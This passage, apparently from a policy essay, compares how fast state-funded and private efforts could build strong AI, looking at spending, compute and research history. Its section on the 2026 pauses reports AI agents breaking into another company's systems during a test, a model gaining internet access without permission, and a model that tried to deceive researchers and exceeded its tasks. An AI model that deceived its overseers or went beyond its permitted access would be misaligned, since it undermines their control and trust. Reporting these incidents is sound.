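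NASA's estimate came from a model based on earlier space projects, so it partly measured how unusual SpaceX was. After NASA's analysts visited the company and corrected the model's inputs, the estimates fell to about $1.4 billion for a traditional contract and about $440 million for a fixed-price one. This threefold difference is more persuasive than the tenfold one because it compares two ways of buying the same rocket. Under a traditional contract, the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the contractor has less reason to save money, and the government checks its work more closely.

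Higher cost does not always mean a later finish, since a rich government could spend three times as much and still finish on the same day. But extra reviews and paperwork take time as well as money. Congress ordered NASA's large rocket, the Space Launch System, in 2010 with a target of 2016, and it first flew in November 2022, six years late. It is much larger than Falcon 9, so the only useful comparison here is with its own schedule.

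SpaceX did this with government help. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay it $278 million, later increased to $396 million, for reaching milestones in developing Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule. The agreement was outside ordinary procurement rules and left most design decisions to SpaceX. NASA also promised to buy cargo flights. NASA avoided the government's own slow methods by setting a goal and letting a company do the building, much as a DARPA programme manager would.

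SpaceX could also build on half a century of rocket engineering. Its engine used a type of fuel injector developed for the Apollo lunar lander. Success was also easy to recognise, because the rocket either reached orbit or did not. NASA could structure payments for an AI programme the same way, but it is much harder to say what should count as halfway to strong AI.

### Can the DARPA model avoid the delays?

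DARPA is the best counterexample to the fourth premise. Its exemption from most procurement rules has lasted since 1989, through changes of president and long periods without a national emergency. If the main obstacle to strong AI is a missing idea, a programme of this kind could spend years looking for it without being slowed much by government delays.

DARPA, however, pays for research and does not run industrial construction. Its fastest AI contracts were worth up to $1 million each. The first phase of the centre that Argonne is planning would cost at least 6,000 times as much, which is more than DARPA spends in a year on all its programmes. Congress can tolerate a manager losing a small sum on a bad idea, and a study of machine learning does not force people out of their homes. A project costing tens of billions of dollars attracts rival contractors, local objections and questions from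 members of Congress whose districts might get the jobs. The rules that slow such projects often exist because somebody once wasted money or built something harmful in a hurry.

At that scale, the record better supports the claim that exemptions don't last. Groves's organisation handed over to a civilian commission at the start of 1947, less than four and a half years after he took charge. The Defense Department's formal role in the vaccine effort ended in December 2021, after about 19 months. Both exemptions lasted long enough because the work was nearly done when the emergency ended. Strong AI might take three years or fifteen, and a government that suspended its rules with no end date would soon have to justify doing so.

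### When slowness would decide the outcome

The argument that government is too slow is strongest against a government that tries to build its own data centres and train a frontier model in peacetime. It would need new money from Congress, permits, chips and scarce staff, and each year of delay would leave it further behind companies that were already expanding. It would probably lose to them even if both started level. An emergency could change that if the government already knew what to build and would pay for several attempts at once, but the government would still need a method that works.

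The argument is much weaker against a DARPA-style programme that looks for new methods and rents its compute. Its researchers could start work while companies dealt with the land, power and chips, so most government delays would not hold them up. The programme would still need an approved budget and a company willing to rent it enough computing power, and the companies with the most to rent might be its competitors.

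## Why private companies lead, and what limits them

A government programme that rents compute would probably have to rent it from companies, because they own most of it. A company can sell one AI model while it develops the next, and spend the income on more chips. A public laboratory usually has to ask its ministry for more money.

### From revenue to the next model

A company trains a model and charges people to use it. Investors see sales growing and put in more money than customers have paid so far. The company spends the money from customers and investors on compute and staff, trains a better model, and sells it to more people.

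Anthropic's accounts show this in unusual detail, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as before. Those costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue had covered only half of these costs in early 2025, but a year later it covered all of them and most of the other running costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

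Anthropic still needs investors because it must book much of its computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will use. Its sales figures help it attract them. As of September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold.

AI companies also use their models to do research. An engineer can ask a model to program an experiment, run it and summarise the results, which leaves more time for deciding what to try next. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. OpenAI also aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

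The revenue figures are fairly trustworthy, since a company that misstates its finances in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in its headline. That figure is easier to misread, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic's valuation had risen, so notes that investors could exchange for its shares had become more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders know less about its finances.

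Claims about faster research deserve more caution. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times rests partly on evidence that the company did not let it publish. Even an accurate report of how much faster AI does one task can exaggerate the effect on the whole project. If a task takes up a share *p* of the researchers' time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

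Suppose programming takes half of research time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement in AI programming could more than double its speed. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, which depend on chips.

### When companies took the lead

Universities released most of the important machine-learning models until 2014, according to the 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. In 2025 companies released 87 notable models, universities released one, the two jointly released five, and other organisations released two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes these numbers from Epoch AI's hand-compiled list of models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. Other judges would choose a somewhat different list, but the gap is far too large for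 that to explain. The list also can't include secret military models.

Companies took the lead in computing power later. Pilz and colleagues compiled a database of 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies owned less than 40% of its computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The database covers only 10–20% of the world's total, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift may have been larger.

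The most powerful company machines grew 2.7-fold a year over this period and the most powerful public ones 1.9-fold. Since

2.7 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.4

the companies gained about 40% on the public sector each year, enough to double their relative position every two years. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan had cost about $600 million and the hardware for Colossus about $7 billion.

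In mid-2023 the US government still owned the largest known AI supercomputer, Frontier at Oak Ridge, but companies had been releasing most of the notable models for years. Frontier had not kept the government ahead because it built the machine for many kinds of science and did not use it mainly to train ever larger AI models. Companies had a reason to train such models once they could sell the results. A state that wants to catch up would therefore have to decide how to use its machines as well as buy more of them.

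### Why firms may do too little research

Economists have long argued that private firms will not do enough research if left to themselves. Richard Nelson set out one reason in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm that studies a basic scientific question cannot predict what it will find, and the answer may turn out to be most useful in an industry where the firm has no business. It cannot patent a law of nature either. The firm will pay for the research only if

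its share of the benefit × total benefit > cost

Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $40 million to society, but a firm could capture only a fifth of that value. The firm would get back only $8 million, so it would turn the project down, and society would miss a net gain of $30 million. Nelson thought that firms with many different products would do more basic research, because they have more chances to use an unexpected result.

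Kenneth Arrow gave further reasons why firms underinvest in research in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research is risky, and a firm can't easily insure against failure, because researchers who would be paid anyway have less reason to succeed. Knowledge is also easy to copy. Society gains most if everyone can use a discovery for free, but then the firm that paid for it earns nothing. Selling the discovery is difficult too, because a buyer wants to know what it is before paying and afterwards no longer needs to pay. Arrow expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, and he concluded that governments or other bodies that do not need a profit should fund it.

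AI companies invest heavily, but most of their money goes into scaling. A company can keep the benefits of scaling by charging for access to a model without releasing its parameters. It is much harder to keep the benefits of an idea. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI got much of the benefit by using the design in ChatGPT, which reached the public before any comparable Google product.

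Google's decision to do that research still counts against a strong version of the argument, in which firms leave basic ideas to the state. The decision fits Nelson's exception, because Google could use better language software in translation, search and advertising.

### What AI companies owe to public research

Public money paid for much of the early work behind today's models. One example is AlexNet, a program that Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered in a 2012 contest to identify objects in photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, a collection of simple units with connections that are adjusted during training. Its first five guesses missed the right answer for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

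Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had made AlexNet's training method widely known in a 1986 paper, partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research. From 2004, a Canadian research institute with government funding supported Hinton's work on neural networks, when most of the field preferred other methods. A university team led by Fei-Fei Li had collected the photographs used to train AlexNet. Google bought the new company formed by AlexNet's three creators in 2013, and one of them, Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI.

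But AlexNet also relied on privately funded technology. It ran on two Nvidia chips designed for video games, so gamers had helped pay for AI research. Nvidia also made the software that let researchers use the chips for other calculations, though the software's lead developer, Ian Buck, had begun similar work at Stanford with DARPA support.

Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, also came from university research. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described it in 2014 in work at the University of Montreal that Canadian public agencies helped to fund. Earlier translation programs converted a whole sentence into one fixed set of numbers before translating it. With attention, the program could look back at the most relevant words of the original each time it produced a new word. Google's team then built the transformer around attention, in a design that no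 longer had to process text one word at a time, so developers could spread the training over many chips.

Post-training also builds on research by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who began working together at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s on a project that the US Air Force funded. They developed reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that companies now use to train reasoning models.

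These cases are good evidence that an additional public programme can make strong AI arrive sooner, although companies might eventually have found the same ideas. They are weaker evidence that the programme would finish first. It took 26 years to get from the 1986 paper on neural networks to AlexNet. Few investors would have waited that long, but once the method worked, a company could buy the team within months.

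### Does public research encourage private research?

More public research could also lead companies to do less of their own, either because they leave the work to the state or because the state hires the people they need. The net effect on company research is hard to measure because governments often fund research in industries that are already promising, where companies would have spent more anyway.

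Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen dealt with this problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025) by looking at changes in defence research spending. Military budgets change with wars and politics, mostly regardless of an industry's commercial prospects. Using data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms, they found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5–6% in privately funded research. For example, if a government spent $1 billion on research in an industry and firms spent $5 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would lead firms to spend about $250–300 million more.

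They also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries. An American programme could therefore help Chinese companies as well as American ones, which would make strong AI arrive sooner without giving the United States a bigger lead.

The result may not hold for AI in 2026, because it is an average over many industries and most of the data comes from before the present boom. Extra money cannot quickly produce more research if too few people are qualified to do it. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that much of the extra federal research money in the United States went into higher pay for researchers, including at firms that received none of it. A new programme that tried to hire the same engineers and buy the same chips as OpenAI could likewise push up pay and chip prices. One that paid universities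 to explore neglected methods would compete less with the companies.

### Secrecy and repeated work

AI companies keep their methods secret, which reduces the problem Arrow described. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

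Secrecy makes it easier to profit from an idea, but rivals then have to discover it again. Suppose three companies each spend six months finding the same training method. If they had shared their results, they could have solved three problems in that time by taking one each. Repetition can still help when nobody knows which approach will work, because several independent attempts make it more likely that somebody succeeds soon.

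Secrecy in this industry probably keeps rivals from matching an advance for months rather than years. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but four months later DeepSeek came close to matching it with R1 and published its method. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Some of these gaps would probably be much wider if rivals could not learn or rediscover one another's methods.

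### Customers and investors

Companies cannot use all their compute to develop the next model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. In mid-2025, Meta split its chips roughly equally between its most advanced AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users.

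A state could devote all its computers to research, though it would give up the income that customers provide. The advantage might also be smaller than it seems, since Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 already went to research and training.

Anthropic and OpenAI have grown quickly partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and they cannot do that indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. After five years they would have

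20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

of all the AI compute in the world. From then on their compute could grow hardly any faster than the supply of new chips. They could still improve their methods, but more compute would come more slowly.

Private companies might run out of money before they build strong AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to a summary in its *AI data centers*. Companies in that position have to borrow or draw on savings to build more. Anthropic has signed compute agreements that could cost it up to $807 billion over the coming decade, by a New York Times count, although some are conditional. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they could lose money on both if demand for its models fell.

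Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and fell to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a lower share price does not reduce the money a company has already raised. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, which raised another $81 billion. In August, Epoch's Campbell Hutcheson concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. A longer slump would matter more and would give a state an opportunity, because a government can often borrow when investors have lost confidence in an industry.

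### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also choose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI told the public the following month that it had slowed its training, and it shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Several more interruptions followed:

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
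|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |

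OpenAI stopped training in September after a research model got limited access to the internet without permission. The company had teams of AI agents look for other ways out and fixed the weaknesses they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The cancellation did not delay OpenAI for long, since its later GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two best public models by the end of the year.

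Anthropic's delay of its latest frontier model was still in force in December. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher safety standard. The company is moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with their progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

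Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. The wait slows down a step that might otherwise let the leading company pull further ahead. If Anthropic trained a new internal model every two months, the newest one would be unavailable for this research about a quarter of the time.

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. When OpenAI announced its first pause, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In October, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic delayed its next model anyway a month later. Amodei has acknowledged that such delays set a company back, and he considers six weeks substantial when competitors are only a few months apart.

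A six-week pause would make little difference to a state that is years behind. In the earlier example, where a company needs three more years and a government programme needs six, the company would have to pause 26 times for the programme to catch up. The company could also keep improving its methods during a pause in training if its researchers kept working.

A law could hold the companies back for longer. Amodei has proposed one that would let regulators block the training of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable, but he opposes stopping AI development altogether. In the essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he argues that a halt is not feasible and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A legal limit would help a government programme overtake the companies only if the government exempted its own researchers,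 so they could work on systems it considered too dangerous for anyone else to train.

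## How much money matters

The companies that lead in AI spend far more on it than any public agency does. If money explains most of their lead, a rich state could overtake them by outspending them. Whether this would work depends on what the money can buy and how long the purchases take to become useful.

### A survey from 2009

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) put the question to 21 specialists at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington in March 2009. Hardly anyone was paying for strong AI at the time. Eleven of the specialists were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others did research for companies or independent organisations.

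The respondents estimated when machines would be able to pass the Turing test by seeming human in conversation, do the schoolwork of a third-grader, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass human intelligence. They then answered again, assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year.

Extra money moved respondents' predicted dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). Without it, the median respondent gave a machine a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

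Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article on the survey. Many also expected funders to choose badly, and several cited failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. Some thought the money would do harm by drawing researchers' attention to getting rich and running large organisations. One argued that each generation of tools has to mature before anyone can build the next, which takes time whatever the budget. Several wanted modest grants for many groups with different approaches.

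Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts were sincere, since the respondents would have been among the first to benefit from the money. But nobody in the field had any experience of a budget that size, and some forms mistakenly said $1 billion instead of $100 billion. AI Impacts also suspects that people who attend such a conference are unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive, which leaves fewer years for funding to save. If someone surveyed in 2009 expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2020, funding could have brought that date forward by eleven years at most.

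A shift of a few years among 21 people is small compared with how much experts' dates for strong AI vary. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date that AI researchers gave for human-level AI moved by 13 years between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Different wordings of the question produced medians more than 69 years apart.

Money on this scale eventually came, mostly from companies and investors. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025. In the same year Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. This result came 15 years before the survey's median date, though it isn't quite the same milestone. When respondents asked, the survey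 team had encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation, which is harder to fake.

The respondents were right that the main advances, such as AlexNet and the transformer, would come from small groups. They were probably also right that $100 billion would have achieved little in 2009, because nobody knew what to spend it on. Most favoured combining several techniques, and the most popular single technique was probability theory, not the neural networks that companies later scaled up. Large budgets became useful once researchers had a method that kept improving with more compute.

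*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) calls the period when researchers understand the problem well enough for a Manhattan-style effort to bring AGI much closer the "runway". It cites DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative as a case where a state wrongly believed it had reached the runway. In 2026 companies know how to turn money into better models, but they don't know whether the same method will lead to strong AI. A state that spent $100 billion a year on that method now would still be gambling, though less than if it had done so in 2009.

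### What governments and companies spend

People who compare public and private spending on AI often set sums side by side that measure different things.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4.3 billion in 2026 | All of the agency's research, of which AI is a part |
| Federal AI research outside defence | $3.1 billion requested | Research on AI, and other research that involves it |
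| Genesis Mission | $434 million in first-year grants, over $5 billion pledged | Mostly the use of AI in other sciences |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Capital expenditure of every kind |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year now | Every cost of building the bomb |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | About 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year now | The whole agency |

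The president has asked Congress to raise DARPA's budget to $5.0 billion for 2027. The figure of $3.1 billion requested for federal AI research comes from a government progress report on 2020 to 2024, which ExecutiveGov summarises. Of that, $1.9 billion was for "core AI". NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, defines this as work with a primary emphasis on AI. The rest was for projects with another main purpose. The $3.1 billion was about a tenth of the $32 billion a year that an advisory commission created by Congress had recommended. SCSP (2024), a think tank, complained that actual spending was still far below that target.

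In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) find that US federal AI contracts are rising sharply and remain concentrated in the Defense Department, though they think the government is still experimenting. By Stanford HAI's count, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put 14 times as much into AI in 2025 alone.

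The Genesis Mission's computers are the part of the programme that most resembles the companies' spending. The Department of Energy has asked Congress for $1.2 billion to set up several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop. That equals roughly 14 hours of capital expenditure by the four companies, which spend about $2 billion a day. In June 2026 an appropriations committee supported the mission but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, AGU (2026) reports.

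In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what the four companies expect to spend and thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless the industry slows down. Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies goes up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Only part of this pays for research on frontier models. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's capital expenditure was $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud business. The rest included warehouses and delivery equipment. Google spent about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking and 35% on data centres, and much of that capacity runs search, videos and other firms' software. Suppose that 80% of the four companies' $730 billion is for AI, that frontier developers use half of the resulting capacity, and that half of their use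 is research and training. Then

$730 billion × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ $146 billion

The 80% is a guess, and the other two shares only roughly match Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025. But the result is close to what the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would amount to today. A state that spent that much only on frontier research would be a serious competitor.

Capital expenditure also differs from an annual budget because it buys things that last for years. Google expects its servers to last six years, so a company that buys $60 billion of such servers uses up about $10 billion of their value each year. A state that rented the same servers for one year would have to cover that $10 billion, the electricity and the owner's profit, but not the full purchase price. So comparing DARPA's annual budget with the companies' capital expenditure exaggerates how much less compute a government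 programme could use if it rented.

Share of GDP measures how much of its economy a country was willing to divert to one goal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives a peak of 0.4% for both projects. Epoch AI's 0.8% is higher partly because it covers all of NASA. According to the Congressional Research Service, NASA received $4.5 billion in 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. By that ratio, NASA's share would be about 0.6%, so the two sources must also measure NASA's spending differently.

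By the same measure, private spending is already larger than either project's. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. That is five times the Manhattan Project's peak share, although the companies build some of their data centres abroad and use them for many purposes.

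### From money to a training run

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out for Epoch AI how much training such sums could buy. They imagined that from 2025 the US government spent $244 billion a year for three years, then used all the chips it had bought for a single training run of 100 days. The calculation multiplies seven numbers:

| Factor | Value | Meaning |
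|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion | NASA's peak share of GDP |
| Hardware share | 0.8 | The other fifth pays for everything except hardware |
| Three years of purchases | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | A dollar buys 30% more computing each year |
| Computing per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second | The value for Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Length of the run | 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds | 100 days |
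| Utilisation | 0.4 | Chips do useful work at 40% of their top speed |
| Number format | 2 | Chips work twice as fast with shorter, less precise numbers |

The first three factors give $779 billion of hardware at 2025 prices. At 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, that hardware could perform 1.7 × 10²² operations a second, or 1.5 × 10²⁹ in 100 days. Allowing for utilisation reduces this to 5.9 × 10²⁸, and using shorter numbers doubles that to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Because the factors are multiplied together, halving the budget to the Manhattan Project's share would halve the result.

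Berg and Ho checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales. They estimate that the United States is likely to have AI chips equivalent to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, and that a project controlling all of them could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The speed, utilisation and number format from the first calculation give about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The headline estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the compute xAI used for Grok 3, the largest run at the time, and about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The compute in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, which would put such a run in the second half of 2029. The national project would reach that scale up to two years earlier, and part of that lead would come from pooling computers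 that already existed.

By the same formula, a smaller budget of $5 billion a year, about as much as DARPA may receive in 2027, would pay for a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about five times the estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025. But it would take three years of purchases, and the largest private runs would grow 64-fold in that time if the trend continued. DARPA would also have nothing left for experiments or its other research.

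Berg and Ho estimate that a run this large would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could find it, since power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other buyers'. But the estimate may be too low. It assumes that chips work at 40% of their top speed, and a chip at that speed still draws most of its full power. If Berg and Ho scaled power down in proportion to speed, the true need could be up to two and a half times as high.

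#### How the companies' spending changes the result

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that an Apollo-sized AI programme would cost $244 billion a year, including about $195 billion for hardware. That annual budget is a third of the capital expenditure four companies plan for 2026. If only half of the companies' spending goes on servers, they will still buy nearly twice as much hardware as the programme would. A state could assemble a bigger training run than any one company, because no company puts all its chips into one run. But to outspend the industry, it would need a budget far larger than Apollo's.

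A late start removes most of the advantage. Suppose the government began buying chips in January 2027 and followed the same three-year plan. Hardware would be two years better, so the calculation would give

1.2 × 10²⁹ × 1.3² ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

by the end of 2029. If the largest private runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 3, they would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ by then. The state would spend more than $700 billion and finish with a slightly smaller run than the leading company. The fourfold trend may not last, because no company can increase its share of the world's chips for ever. In that case the state's run could still be the largest.

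Berg and Ho also leave out what the state's orders would do to prices. Companies already buy most of the best chips that manufacturers can produce. If the state ordered another $195 billion worth, manufacturers could not expand their factories immediately, so some of the money would only raise prices. The state could instead use its legal powers to take chips that companies had ordered. This would slow its competitors as well as speed up its own work, so it would help the state to be first but do less to make strong AI arrive sooner.

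### What money cannot hurry

Money can speed up only part of a project, because some steps have to follow one another however much the project spends. Suppose a project needs two years of these steps and four years of other work. If money makes the other work three times as fast, the project takes three years and four months instead of six years. If the other work goes ten times as fast, the project still takes almost two and a half years.

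Scaling up a model involves many steps that must be done in order. Developers first train small models to find settings that work, then run larger tests to catch problems that appear only at scale. Suppose a team can safely increase its training compute fivefold at a time and needs six months to train, examine and correct each model. A 500-fold increase takes four such stages, or two years, even if all the chips are ready on the first day. A team that skipped the stages might start its largest run earlier and then have to abandon it. Berg and Ho suggest that the need for such tests may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required more work than the company expected.

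Getting electricity and building data centres also take time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running its first chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. OpenAI opened the first phase of its centre in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model of a 100-megawatt American centre, a year's delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the centre's lifetime value. Doubling the price of its electricity costs $441 million, so a company should be willing to pay twice as much for power if it can open a year earlier.

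Companies already pay for speed where they can. A state that offered more money would often be bidding for the same sites, turbines and electricians, so its legal powers would help it more than its budget. Late suppliers can hold up a project even when money is available. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

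Even where money does buy more compute at once, each addition achieves less than the one before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows:

error ∝ compute^−0.05

Ten times the compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 11%, and 500 times lowers it by about 27%. These percentages are hard to translate into ability. A small fall in error can be enough for a model to write a computer program that works instead of one that doesn't, so the useful returns may shrink more slowly than the formula suggests. But a country cannot expect to double its models' abilities by doubling its budget.

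China's progress suggests that a large advantage in money can produce only a small lead. Private AI investment in China in 2025 was $12.4 billion, about a 23rd of the American total, according to Quartz, which drew on Stanford's AI Index. Yet in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one. The true difference in spending is smaller, because Chinese state investment funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Chinese companies can also learn from American models and papers. Money probably matters more for reaching a new level of capability first than for reaching it a few months later.

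### A simple model of the race

Economists who study research races often use a model from *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979). In the model, several firms compete to make the same invention, and the first to succeed wins the whole prize. A firm that spends more on research is more likely to succeed early, but no amount of spending guarantees it.

A version of this model can compare a state with private companies. The numbers below only illustrate how the model works, and they are not a forecast. Suppose route *i* spends *xᵢ* a year and succeeds at a constant rate

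*hᵢ* = *aᵢxᵢᵇ*

where *a* measures how efficiently the route uses its money and *b* measures how quickly returns diminish. If *b* is 1, doubling the budget doubles the rate of success. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the budget raises the rate by only 41%. A rate of 0.2 a year means that the route would need five years on average. Route *i*'s chance of being first is its share of all the rates:

chance of being first = *hᵢ* ÷ (sum of all *h*)

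Let the private companies spend $725 billion a year, close to the four companies' planned capital expenditure, and let the state be equally efficient. With *b* = 0.5, a state that spends $5 billion has a chance of

√5 ÷ (√5 + √725) ≈ 8%

If it spends $244 billion, its chance rises to about 37%. Other values of *b* give quite different results:

| State's yearly spending | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.25 |
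|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.7% | 8% | 22% |
| $122 billion | 14% | 29% | 39% |
| $244 billion | 25% | 37% | 43% |

Faster-diminishing returns help the smaller spender, because the companies gain less from their extra billions. Economists who compare firms' patents with their research budgets often estimate a *b* of around 0.5, but strong AI may differ from an average patent. A new idea may need little money, but a large training run has a minimum cost, and spending less than that achieves nothing. The model gives the $5 billion programme some chance of success even if it could never afford the final run.

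The result also depends on how much private spending goes into frontier research and how it is divided. If only the $146 billion from the earlier example goes into frontier research, the chances with *b* = 0.5 rise to 16% for the small programme and 56% for the large one. If four companies each spend a quarter of the $725 billion, their combined rate is twice that of one company spending the whole sum, because each has its own diminishing returns. The state's chances then fall to 4% and 22%. Part of this drop comes from the model's assumption that the four companies' attempts are independent, when in practice they try many of the same ideas.

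#### Starting late

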